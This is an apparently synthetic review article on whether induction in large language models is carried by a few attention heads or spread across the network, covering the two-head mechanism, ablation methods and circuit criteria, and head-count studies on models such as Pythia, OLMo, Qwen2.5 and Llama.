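# Is induction in large language models carried by a small circuit or by most of the network?

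## What induction is, and what it would take to isolate it

In language models, induction is the ability to continue a pattern that has already occurred in the input. If "A B" appears early in a text and "A" appears again later, the model predicts "B" with high probability. This works for surnames and stock phrases, and also for strings of random symbols that never appeared in the training text. Induction matters to researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, because they could trace it to two components working together in very small models. Researchers disagree about whether large models contain such a compact mechanism.

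### The parts of a transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, in which each position has a running vector called the residual stream. This vector starts as an embedding, a representation of the token at that position. The components of each layer read from the vector and add their output to it, and that output stays available to later layers unless a later component cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability.

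The components are of two kinds, MLPs and attention heads. An MLP, or feed-forward block, processes each position separately. An attention head moves information from one position to another, using four matrices, Q, K, V and O. If xᵢ is the residual stream at position i, the head computes a query Qxᵢ and a key Kxⱼ for every position j up to and including i. The dot product of query and key is the attention score, and a normalising step turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The head then adds the weighted sum of the vectors OVxⱼ to the stream at position i. So Q and K determine where information comes from, while V and O determine what gets moved. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that one can study these two halves of a head separately, and their account of induction depends on this separation.

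### Two heads, step by step

Elhage and his colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied toy transformers with no MLPs and at most two layers of attention. In one-layer models, the heads learned little more than fixed associations, in which an earlier token and the current token together raise the score of a third. Two-layer models also developed heads that could repeat sequences that had never appeared in training. The researchers called these induction heads.

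One of their test passages was the opening of the first Harry Potter book, in which the name "Dursley" recurs. A typical tokeniser splits the name into "D", "urs" and "ley". If the model has read the full name once and, some sentences later, reaches "Mrs. Durs", the right continuation is "ley".

In the first layer, a previous-token head at the position of the first "ley" attends one step back, to "urs", and adds a transformed copy of "urs" to the residual stream. The vector at "ley" now encodes the token's own identity and, in other directions, the identity of its predecessor. The head does this at every position, whether or not the token there recurs later.

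At the second "urs", the query of the second-layer induction head encodes the current token, "urs". The head's keys draw on what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at the first "ley" also encodes "urs". The query and key match, so the head puts nearly all of its attention on "ley". The value comes from the embedding of "ley". The head copies it to the current position in a form that raises the logit of "ley", and the model completes the name. When the current token has no earlier occurrence, the head attends to the first token of the input and adds almost nothing.

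A later head that reads an earlier head's output is said to compose with it. The earlier output can enter through the query, the key or the value, and here it enters through the key, hence the name K-composition. Let e(t) be the embedding of token t, and let V′ and O′ be the matrices of the previous-token head. If that head puts all its attention on the preceding token, the stream at "ley" after the first layer contains e(ley) + O′V′e(urs). The induction head's score for attending from the second "urs" to "ley" then contains the term

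Q e(urs) · K O′V′ e(urs)

with the same token on both sides. Training has only to shape this product of matrices so that identical tokens give a large number and different tokens a small one. The head will then find the successor of any repeated token, whatever the token is. Without the previous-token head, the key at "ley" would encode only "ley", and a query for "urs" would have nothing to match. This is why the mechanism needs two layers.

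Elhage and colleagues checked this account in two main ways. First, they gave the model a string of random tokens repeated three times, so that knowing which words usually follow others would not help. The heads still attended to the right places. Second, they examined the weights directly. A matrix that maps tokens onto themselves tends to have positive eigenvalues, and the induction heads had strongly positive ones for both matching and copying. They conceded that eigenvalues are an imperfect measure of copying, but this check does not depend on any particular text.

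They also described the two-head arrangement as the minimal way to build an induction head, which allows for other ways. In some two-layer models they saw a head that attended a little further back than the previous token, presumably so that the induction head could match on more than one token (in the example, "D" as well as "urs"). A model whose residual stream carries positional information can instead look up where "urs" appeared before, add one to that position, and attend there.

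### Two definitions under one name

Multiplying out the weights in this way is far harder in a model with dozens of layers and MLPs between them. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore defined an induction head by its behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that is then repeated. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The sequence is random because, on ordinary prose, a head that attends to any earlier word that would fit well in the next slot could be mistaken for an induction head. Olsson and colleagues found a continuum of scores, with a clear subset of heads far above chance, so any count of the induction heads in a model depends on a cut-off.

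The term "induction head" has both a mechanistic definition, which specifies how a head gets its keys, queries and values, and a behavioural one, which specifies only what the head does on a test. A head that works by the two-head mechanism will pass the test, but a head that works in some other way may pass it too.

*Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post by a researcher who had spent six months at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, discusses the confusion this causes. The researcher had met many people who wrongly believed that somebody had already worked out the mechanism in large models. In-context learning is a model's improvement at prediction as it reads more of its input. The claim that induction heads may account for most of it in large models concerns heads that researchers picked out by the behavioural test, whereas the two-head circuit comes from toy models.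 A reader who sees induction heads introduced as that circuit, and then sees the claim, can easily conclude that a known circuit explains in-context learning.

A high score also doesn't show what a head does on real text. Repeated random tokens have no regularity except the repetition, so a head that does something more complex with prose may only perform induction on them. For example, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Four of the heads they identified score in the top tenth for both prefix matching and copying. Two of those copy the correct name to the output. The other two are in earlier layers and pass the position of the repeated name to later heads, which helps the model avoid "John".

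The test can also miss relevant heads. In a comment under the post on common confusions, its author reported heads in GPT-2 small that depend heavily on distant context yet score low as induction heads. Researchers in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal, have found "fuzzy" induction heads that match words across languages, or a word with its antonym, where no token repeats.

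Many heads may therefore pass the test in a model that does not contain many copies of the two-head mechanism, and the rest of the network may contribute to induction even when few heads pass. From here on, "induction head" is used in the behavioural sense, the only one available at every scale, and "the two-head mechanism" means the one Elhage and colleagues describe.

### Switching parts off

A claim that certain components carry a behaviour is a claim about what the model would do without them, or without everything else. Researchers test this by ablation, which means overwriting a component's output while the model runs and measuring how much worse the model does. The result depends a good deal on what they replace the output with.

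Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. This is simple but arbitrary, since later components may depend on the average output as a constant offset, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of inputs. This removes only the information that varies within the set, so the result depends on which set is chosen. Wang's team averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over the original sentences would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice. Similarly, in a study of induction, an average over texts that all contain repetitions may still encode that something has been repeated. Resampling ablation replaces the output with the component's output on a different input. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* uses it to test proposed explanations of a model's behaviour.

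Ablation lets us define what it means for part of a model to perform a task. We treat the model M as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the flows of information between them. A circuit C is a subgraph, which we run by ablating everything outside it. F is a score on the task, such as the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers, averaged over many inputs. Wang's team judged their circuit by three criteria.

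Faithfulness requires the circuit's score, F(C), to be close to the full model's score, F(M). Their circuit of 26 heads came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, or 87% of its performance. Faithfulness alone is a weak requirement, because a smaller version that left out two of the circuit's seven classes of heads did about equally well.

Completeness requires the circuit to include everything the model uses. If a model has two separate copies of the two-head mechanism, and either is enough, a circuit containing only one copy is perfectly faithful but incomplete. Ablating that copy in both the circuit and the full model exposes the omission, because the circuit fails completely while the model still works. In general, for every subset K of the circuit, F(C without K) should be close to F(M without K). The number of subsets grows exponentially, so checking them all is infeasible. Wang's circuit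 did well on random subsets and on whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst case found subsets where the two scores differed by as much as 3.09, almost the circuit's entire score.

Minimality requires that the circuit have no unnecessary parts. In its simplest form, the criterion is that removing any part reduces faithfulness. Both copies in the imaginary model would fail this test, since either can be removed without harm. Wang and colleagues therefore required only that, for each component, there be some set K of other components such that removing the component does harm once K is gone. Every head in either copy meets this requirement, because it becomes indispensable once the other copy is removed.

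Experiments on induction often report a single percentage instead, the loss recovered. Loss measures how badly a model predicts, so lower is better.

loss recovered = (ablated loss − explained loss) / (ablated loss − full loss)

The full loss is the intact model's loss. The ablated loss is the loss when the components being studied get the wrong input. The explained loss is the loss when experimenters restore the true input only along the paths that are important according to the explanation. In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a Redwood study of a two-layer model without MLPs, the full loss on a selected set of tokens was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the researchers replaced the induction heads' outputs with their outputs on another text. An explanation that brought the loss down to 0.173 would recover 0.040 of the 0.053 increase, or about 75%.

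The quantity can exceed 100%, for example when an explanation omits something that was hurting the predictions, and it can be negative, so it is not a true fraction despite its name. It also depends on the ablation used in the denominator. The Redwood researchers ablated only the induction heads, so a score of 100% in their study would mean that the explanation fully accounts for what those heads contribute, but it would not show how much of the model's induction happens elsewhere.

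### When a subgraph counts as isolated

A subgraph isolates induction if it is small, it reproduces the behaviour with the rest of the model disabled, and disabling it makes the behaviour disappear. Each condition is easy to meet on its own. For example, the whole network reproduces its own behaviour, and disabling the token embeddings stops induction because every behaviour depends on them.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) turn the last two conditions into scores in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Sufficiency is the fraction of full performance that remains when only the subgraph is active. Necessity is one minus the fraction that remains when the subgraph is ablated. They recommend comparing both scores with those of random sets of components of the same size. This is sensible because ablating enough components, whichever they are, will eventually break a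 model. They also report that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. An induction circuit that fell somewhat short of perfect scores would therefore be typical, and the shortfall alone would be poor evidence that induction is spread through the network.

Smallness is the vaguest condition, because two people can count the same circuit correctly and still disagree about whether it is small. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as 1.1% of the model, counting every pair of a head and a token position. Counting only heads, it is 26 out of 144, or 18%. Neither figure includes the MLPs, which they left running throughout. The model could not do the task at all when all the MLPs after the first layer were ablated.

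### What "distributed" can mean

Induction is distributed if no small subgraph reproduces it. But people use "distributed" for several different situations, and an experiment that detects one may miss another.

Induction may depend on dozens of heads and MLPs, each making a small contribution that no other part could supply. Keeping only a few of them would then not be enough for induction, and removing a few would do limited damage.

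Or the model may contain redundant heads, so that a few are enough but removing those few changes little because others do the same job. When Wang's team knocked out all three of the heads that copied the correct name to the output, the score fell by only 5% because other heads took over. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* finds such compensation across the full range of pretraining text, even after a single head is ablated, though it is imperfect and noisy. Some of the repair, possibly 30%, is a side effect of layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream. When one contribution is missing, the scale changes and the remaining contributions count for more. A small effect after an ablation is therefore ambiguous, since the head may have been unimportant or the rest of the model may have compensated. Such redundancy violates the necessity condition but not the sufficiency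 condition.

Another objection is that the parts are shared with other tasks. For example, the GPT-2 heads that pass the induction test also help to pick out the right name. This is compatible with isolability as defined above, which does not require the parts to be used only for induction. Barez and colleagues measure exclusive use separately as specificity, the share of an ablation's total effect across a range of behaviours that falls on the target behaviour. Sharing still matters in experiments, because if an ablation damages many abilities at once, the loss of induction may just reflect general harm.

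The last possibility is that a function could occupy directions in the combined output of several heads, perhaps in different layers, since nothing forces training to put one function in each head. A list of the heads involved would then be long even if a description in terms of directions were short. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found signs of this in *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results from Anthropic. They approximated an attention layer with a large set of learned features. When they tied each feature to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. However, the features for induction still drew mainly on the heads already known as induction heads.

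Researchers hold three broad views of induction in large models. The first is that a small set of heads carries it, much as in the toy models, so a subgraph meeting the three conditions exists. The second is that most of the network takes part, that many components are each needed, and that the heads that pass the behavioural test are only the most conspicuous of them. The third is that induction has a few distinct roles, such as passing each token's identity forward and matching against it later, and that many heads fill each role.

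## The view that a small set of heads carries induction

A few heads plausibly carry induction in large models, as they do in two-layer ones. The two-head mechanism is simple and works for any token, and text is full of repetition, so a model of any size would benefit from learning the mechanism early in training.

### The six arguments of 2022

Olsson and colleagues proposed more broadly that induction heads, including those that match similar as well as identical tokens, account for most in-context learning in large models. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. The 34 models they studied included some with one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and six "full-scale" models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

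| Argument | Kind of evidence | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together during training | Correlational | All sizes |
| Making induction easier to learn brings in-context learning forward | Causal, by changing the architecture | One and two layers |
| Ablating induction heads reduces in-context learning | Causal | Up to six layers |
| Some induction heads also translate or match abstract patterns | Examples only | 13 billion parameters |
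| The weights explain why induction heads should help | Mechanistic reasoning | Small, without MLPs |
| Small and large models look alike on the same measurements | Analogy | Small to 13 billion |

In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed and in-context learning jumped in the same narrow window early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In-context learning rose from under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) to about 0.4 and then stayed there. On the opening of Harry Potter, the models became better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. But this window may be when models first learn to compose layers, which would let other mechanisms form at the same time. The evidence is also coarser for the full-scale models, which had only 14 or 15 saved snapshots each.

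To test the connection, the researchers changed the architecture so that each head's key at position j became a mixture of two keys:

σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

Here α is a number that the head learns, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. A head can then match on the preceding token without help from a previous-token head. One-layer models with this change showed the jump, which ordinary one-layer models never show, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. So access to the preceding token is enough to produce the jump in very small models.

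The ablations are the most direct evidence. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. Ablating most other heads raised the in-context learning score, because a model that is worse at ordinary prediction can improve more from context. However, the researchers held later heads' attention patterns fixed at their values from the intact run. A previous-token head contributes to induction by changing those patterns, so this method hides its contribution and mostly measures the final copying step. The researchers also considered the results only suggestive for models with MLPs, where a head's effect may depend on what the MLPs do with its output.

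The other arguments are weaker. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one induction head attended to the matching words across English, French and German. Another was tested on lines that paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a number for the type of pair, and it put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. This makes it plausible that induction heads do a lot, but a handful of examples can't show how much. The researchers could explain induction heads from the weights only in small models without MLPs. Their last argument was that if the mechanism changed with scale, some measurement should have shown a break, and none did. They recommended caution about extrapolating from small models to larger ones, because larger models have room for kinds of composition that small ones don't.

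Olsson and colleagues called their evidence "preliminary and indirect" and wrote that "we do not have ablations for our full-scale models". They rated their evidence that induction heads supply most in-context learning in large models as medium-strength and correlational.

Later work has narrowed the claim. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ablated heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They found that learning a task from ten examples in the prompt depends mainly on function-vector heads, which carry a compact encoding of the task. In models above a billion parameters, ablating induction heads did about as little harm as ablating random ones if the top function-vector heads were left in place. But on Olsson's measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though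 the margin shrank as models grew.

This counts against the thesis about in-context learning but not against the view that a few heads carry induction, since most of those tasks require more than repeating what followed a token the last time it appeared. But the 2022 arguments don't establish how many heads a large model needs for induction. They make it likely that large models have induction heads and use them, which proponents of the other two views also accept.

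### Circuits of 3 to 11 heads

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, examines how many heads carry induction in several openly available models trained on ordinary text. The models range from 124 million parameters to OLMoE 1B-7B, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for any one token. The test consists of 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. In each, a random pair A B appears once among filler tokens, and the sequence ends with a second A. The model succeeds if its top prediction is B.

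Xu first ranked heads by how varied their outputs were across inputs over the course of training, on the idea that specialised heads respond to content. In the billion-parameter models this ranking favoured general-purpose heads in the first two layers, so the selection really depends on the next step, a screen of every head's attention pattern. At the second A, the screen computes

selectivity = attention on B / (1 / (T − k))

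where T is the number of tokens and k the number of target positions, here one. A head that attends evenly to everything scores about 1. Heads that score at least 50 enter the circuit, which by this formula means putting about 20% of their attention on B. The formula cannot give more than 255 on these sequences, however, and Xu reports an induction score of 681 for one model. The baseline in the actual computation was presumably lower, in which case a head could qualify with less than 20%.

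Xu set the threshold at 50 using Pythia 410M, where ablating all the heads above it reduced accuracy to zero, and then applied it to the other models. Finally, Xu set the outputs of all the selected heads to zero together and compared the damage with that from ablating the same number of random heads in the same layers. Without this control, a large effect might only mean that the layers are important.

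| Model | Heads in circuit | Accuracy, intact | Without the circuit | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 11 of 384 | 3.7% | 0.0% | – |
| Pythia 1B | 3 of 128 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 of 256 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 of 256 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

All four circuits are small, as this view predicts, with between 1% and 3% of the model's heads. Varying the threshold changed the results only moderately. Ablating two heads caused all the damage in OLMo 1B, while in Pythia 1B it took 6 heads to get down to 0.05% and 11 to reach zero.

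The effect also seems fairly specific to induction. In a companion paper, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), Xu ablated heads that passed an induction screen in the same three billion-parameter models, then tested the models on the "Mary and John" task. Accuracy fell by only one to three percentage points, from 90%, 88% and 59%, so these ablations do not simply break the models.

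The count of three or four heads covers only the copying step. Xu also ablated the eight or nine strongest previous-token heads in each billion-parameter model, and accuracy on the induction test fell to 0.00%, 0.00% and 0.30%. A circuit with both roles is still small, with 11 of the 128 heads in Pythia 1B, where the two groups do not overlap, and at most 12 of 256 in each of the other two models. But the random-control figures for this experiment are identical to those in the table above, even though the previous-token heads are more numerous and lie mostly in earlier layers. Xu appears to have reused the earlier controls, which would leave this result without a proper control.

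### A baseline of 1% to 5%

The bigger problem is the low accuracy in the "intact" column. Before ablation, all three of the billion-parameter models get few of the 2,000 sequences right, with 81 (4.05%), 20 (1.00%) and 96 (4.80%) correct. In OLMo 1B, the whole effect of the ablation is a drop from 20 correct answers to 1.

This is far better than chance, since B is one of about 9,900 possible tokens. But the models fail on at least 95% of the sequences. A likely reason is that the test is unusually hard. When a long passage repeats, several consecutive tokens match, and many induction heads use more than one of them. Here only one token matches, and the pair has occurred once in 256 tokens. Models that fail this test may still be good at induction on ordinary text.

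Accuracy can easily fall to zero when the baseline is low. Top-prediction accuracy measures only whether B has the highest logit. If B narrowly ranks first in 4% of cases before ablation, a modest reduction in its logit can remove nearly all of those successes, even if the remaining heads still raise B well above most other tokens. So an accuracy of 0% doesn't show that the ablated heads supplied all of the model's induction.

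It also means that other ablations can look almost as damaging. In OLMoE, ablating four random heads reduced accuracy from 4.80% to 1.30%. Xu attributes this to many other induction-related heads in the same layers, which is plausible but hard to reconcile with a circuit of four. In another companion paper, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), Xu ablated a single OLMoE head that attends from a token to its earlier occurrence and never scored above 1 on the induction screen. Accuracy fell by 3.2 points, compared with about half a point for random heads. Xu concludes that the screen misses part of the circuit. That seems right, and it means the count of four is too low even for this model.

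The random controls are also unstable. For a wider set of 11 heads in Pythia 1B, one random control raised accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%. Eight more random draws gave between 0.65% and 28.30%, with an average of 8.02%. Xu looked for a mechanism but did not find a consistent one. The highest results show that the model can do much better on this test than its baseline suggests, and that something in the intact network lowers its accuracy. In the lowest draw, a random set of heads removed more than four fifths of the successes. The main comparison uses only one random draw, which is a weak control when draws vary this much.

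Some of the result still holds. OLMo's controls varied much less, from 0.75% to 1.95% over eight draws, so a fall to 0.05% stands out. A GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters started higher, at 16.1%. Ablating three induction heads and three previous-token heads brought it down to 0.85%, while a random control left it at 10.6%. Xu also tested OLMoE on web text, at positions where the right next token had already appeared in the context. Ablating the four-head circuit reduced accuracy there 7.5 times as much as ablating random heads did. This check is the most useful because it doesn't depend on the artificial test, but the ratio doesn't show how much of the model's induction remained.

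Xu's experiments make a good case that the selected heads matter much more for induction than typical heads in the same layers. They do not establish that 3 to 11 heads carry the behaviour, because most of the evidence comes from a task that the models almost always fail.

### Tracing a graph in context

A study of a larger model avoids the baseline problem. Park and colleagues had arranged 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", in a four-by-four grid and given Llama-3.1-8B random walks on it, in which each word neighbours the one before. After about a thousand words, the model put around 90% of its probability on valid next steps, and its internal representations of the words had come to resemble the grid. They took this to mean that the model reorganises its representations to reflect the grid and then uses them to predict the next word.

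*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026), a post in the blog track of the ICLR machine-learning conference, proposes a simpler explanation. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, the two are neighbours, so "bird" is always a valid prediction after the next "apple". A model that has seen several successors of "apple" can divide its probability among them without a map of the grid.

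Arditi ranked all 1,024 heads by how strongly they showed the induction pattern and the previous-token pattern on repeated random tokens, then set the outputs of the top heads to zero.

| Heads ablated | Probability on valid steps |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |
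| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |

A model that knew only which 16 words were in the grid, and spread its probability evenly over them, would score about 0.2, since a word has roughly three neighbours. The intact model does well on this task, scoring about 0.7 above that baseline. The top 4 induction heads account for a little over 40% of this gain, and the top 32, about 3% of all heads, account for about 70%, so a small part of the network has a large effect.

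Accuracy still rose as the model read more of the walk when the top 32 induction heads were ablated, but levelled off when the previous-token heads were ablated. So the model can still learn from the context without its strongest induction heads, either because weaker ones do the same job or because it has another method.

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a sharper cut-off in the same model. With ten examples in the prompt, ablating one induction head had little effect on the model's ability to pick up a pattern, but ablating more than three effectively disabled it.

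Arditi also accounts for the grid-like representations. Previous-token heads add information about each word's predecessor, which on a random walk is always a neighbour. Arditi started with 16 random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors. A plot of the two main directions of variation then showed the grid. In Llama, the grid remained visible after Arditi ablated the top 32 induction heads, but not after Arditi ablated the top 32 previous-token heads. This supports the idea that the grid is a by-product. However, as Arditi acknowledges, it doesn't explain why the grid appears only late in the walk, even though previous-token heads are active from the start.

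Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, replied that induction operates alongside some representation of the overall graph. They gave the same model walks on a grid and on a ring. When they transferred a late-layer residual stream from a grid run into a ring run, the model favoured grid neighbours, even for steps that the ring walk had never contained. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model had already read a long grid walk in the run that produced the vector, so induction could already have put those predictions into it. Their steering experiment is stronger evidence. They averaged the difference between grid and ring runs into a single direction and added it to new ring runs, which recovered about 45% of the difference in predictions. Random directions of the same size did almost nothing.

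### Necessary heads and sufficient ones

According to the conference abstract of Arditi's post, induction circuits can "fully" explain performance on the grid, but the experiments do not establish this. The rule "predict what followed last time" is clearly enough to solve the task, but removing a particular set of heads cannot show whether those heads are enough to carry out the rule in Llama.

The same goes for all the ablations above. They show that some heads are necessary, in the sense that the model does much worse without them, but each experiment leaves the rest of the network running. When Xu ablated three heads in Pythia 1B, the other 125 heads and every MLP stayed active, and any of them could have been preparing the three heads' inputs or processing their outputs. A head at the end of a long chain of computation would look just as important in these tests as a head that does nearly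 all the computation itself.

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) ablated the top induction head in small open models and measured how well the models copied from context. Ablating the MLP in the same layer had a comparable or larger effect. MLPs contribute to many tasks, so this doesn't make them part of an induction circuit, but it means that an induction head's large effect is not unusual for a component of its layer. Barez and colleagues also describe the two-head circuit as sufficient in the two-layer model and the mechanism in larger models as more complex.

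Neither Xu nor Arditi ran the direct test of this view, which would be to ablate everything in a model like Pythia 1B except the dozen or so induction and previous-token heads and measure how much induction remains.

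## The view that induction is spread over most of the network

If a dozen heads cannot perform induction alone, other parts of the network must contribute. They may only support the heads, for example by preparing their inputs, or they may perform most of the induction. An early challenge to the small-circuit view instead questioned whether the heads that pass the induction test should be called induction heads.

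### Whether induction heads exist

The challenge comes from *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a written dialogue between Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda, Buck Shlegeris and Oliver Habryka. Greenblatt and Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, were sceptical of attempts to reverse-engineer models. Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, was more hopeful. Habryka took no part in the exchange about induction.

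Nanda argued that models could have been a complete mess inside, and that the existence of induction heads shows they are not. Shlegeris replied that induction heads don't exist, if the name implies that induction is a good explanation of what those heads do. Shlegeris's favourite measure of an explanation is the proportion of what is going on that it explains, and by that measure the induction hypothesis might explain less than 1%.

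Nanda thought 1% was far too low and proposed replacing the heads with a program that does strict induction, then measuring how much of the loss from mean-ablating them the program recovers. Shlegeris said the program would recover much more than 1%, and guessed 10–20%. Greenblatt thought that was about right, given Redwood's *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* in a two-layer model. Greenblatt also expected the figure to be well above 1% by any measure for small attention-only models, but said 1% might be right for big ones.

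The 10–20% is an estimate for a defined experiment, while the 1% is a judgement about understanding that nobody tied to an experiment. Shlegeris distrusted percentages of loss because GPT-2 small already closes most of the gap in loss between a mean-ablated network and GPT-4, so an explanation can recover most of the loss and still miss everything that makes GPT-4 better. Greenblatt wanted explanations of large models to reach about 99%. Neither the 10–20% nor the 1% was measured on a large model, and both were offered in passing.

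Nanda's position was more moderate than the disagreement suggests. Nanda held that the mechanism is "surprisingly sparse in the head basis", meaning that some heads look very much like induction heads while others seem to have nothing to do with induction. But Nanda didn't claim that any head does only induction or that the mechanism is clean, and pointed out that induction has many variants, such as matching on a long prefix or choosing between B and C when A has preceded both.

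These claims are compatible, because Shlegeris and Nanda were talking about different proportions. Shlegeris's figures measure how much of the heads' contribution is induction, not how much of the model's induction comes from those heads. Suppose that ten heads perform all of a model's induction, but induction makes up only 15% of what each head contributes. Shlegeris would be right that no head is well explained, yet a small circuit would still carry all of the model's induction. The exchange is therefore weaker evidence that induction is spread through the network than it may seem.

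*Some common confusion about induction heads* also leaves open whether the standard description is mostly true with details missing or only a small part of the truth. If one has to pick a single path into a head's queries, keys and values, the two-head mechanism is probably the best choice, but the heads use many more paths, and nobody knew at the time what the extra ones do.

More recent work suggests that looser induction accounts for some of what strict induction leaves out. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, on ordinary text. One head matches by rhyme. At the end of "gleam" it attends to the line break after "dream", because its query represents a vowel sound at the end of a line and its key represents a line break after a similar sound. It then copies the line break, as a literal induction head would. Nanda's program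 would miss this case because "gleam" had not occurred before.

However, Luger and colleagues also found individual heads that perform unrelated tasks. One head known for measuring the width of lines also links the pieces of long words and of years. They concluded that a head's behavior on a narrow task rarely matches its behavior on broad data. Induction was the tidiest of their four case studies, which fits Nanda's picture fairly well, but they did not measure how much of any head's contribution induction explains.

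### More than a handful of heads

There is a fair amount of evidence from several methods that induction in large models involves more than three or four heads. Most counts fall between about 10 and 30 heads.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) gives the clearest counts. Venkatesh gave six models 200 random sequences in which A B appears once and A appears again at the end, measured the loss on predicting B, and then ablated heads one after another until the models had lost 80% of their ability on this task.

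| Model | Heads ablated for 80% damage | Heads in model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 22 | 384 | 5.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 28 | 1,024 | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 336 | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 336 | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 784 | 0.8% |

The sixth model, Pythia-160M, did worse than chance on the test, so there was no above-chance performance to remove. The figure for Pythia-1.4B is 22 heads, twice the 11 that Xu ablated to eliminate correct answers in Pythia-410M, although the two models have the same total number of heads. One likely reason for the difference is that Venkatesh measured loss, which can keep rising after accuracy has reached zero.

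Venkatesh describes induction in Pythia as becoming more distributed with scale because the number of heads involved rises from 22 to 28. But the larger model has almost three times as many heads in total, so the share involved falls by half. Whether this counts as spreading out depends on whether the measure is the effort needed to describe the circuit or the fraction of the network it occupies. The view that most of the network takes part is about the fraction, which is small in both models.

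The low numbers for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models may understate how many heads the ablations affected. These models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own queries but share keys and values. Venkatesh attributes the concentration to this sharing, because disabling one set of keys and values disrupts every head that uses it. In Qwen2.5-7B, seven heads share each set. If each ablation disabled a whole set, the six ablations could have affected up to 42 heads, or about 5% of the total, close to the figure for Pythia-1.4B. Venkatesh concedes that the two families also differ in their training data and methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the architecture.

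*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), which introduces models with a head built to copy from the context, provides another count. Ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 heads with an induction score above 0.3 on random sequences of 128 tokens followed by a repeat. The models with the built-in head had only 4 other heads above that threshold, and they copied better. This suggests that ordinary training spreads induction over more heads than the task requires. But a high score shows only that a head follows the induction pattern, so some of the 13 to 15 may be dispensable.

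Induction also looks fairly thinly spread when researchers study units smaller than heads. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that rewrites a model's internal vector as a sum of a few learned features. *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, a 2026 forum post, ablated the features that scored highest for induction and measured how far copying accuracy fell. Ablating five features lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, 25 by 8.9 and 50 by 10.1, while ablating 50 random features lowered it by less than one point. Ablating the most damaging single head lowered it by 6.6 points. So no small group of features accounts for the whole effect, but the drop does level off, as doubling the number of features from 25 to 50 added only 1.2 points.

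The largest estimate, for GPT-2, comes from *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026), which used the weights alone to sort heads into communities that are well placed to pass information to one another. In GPT-2 small, ablating one community of 30 heads, about a fifth of the model's 144, removed 94.7% of the model's copying from context. The corresponding community in GPT-2 large contains about a quarter of all heads. But the communities were not chosen to be minimal, and the one in GPT-2 small includes heads known for other work, such as picking out the right name in the "Mary and John" task, so the copying could depend on far fewer than 30 heads.

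### The MLPs beside the heads

Counting attention heads leaves out the MLPs, which hold most of a typical model's weights. If induction depends heavily on the MLPs, it could involve most of the network even though most heads don't contribute to it.

In *Reading Without a Reader*, Diego Saldaña Ulloa compared the effects of disabling an attention head and an MLP in Pythia-70M. Setting the output of the top induction head to zero lowered a score for copying from context by 1.41, while doing the same to the MLP in that layer lowered it by 2.16. Saldaña Ulloa also compared the top head with 24 random heads in each of eight small models. Disabling the top head did more damage than disabling any of the random heads in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 models. Saldaña Ulloa concluded that induction circuits play a causal part in copying,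 but did not conclude that attention matters more than the MLPs.

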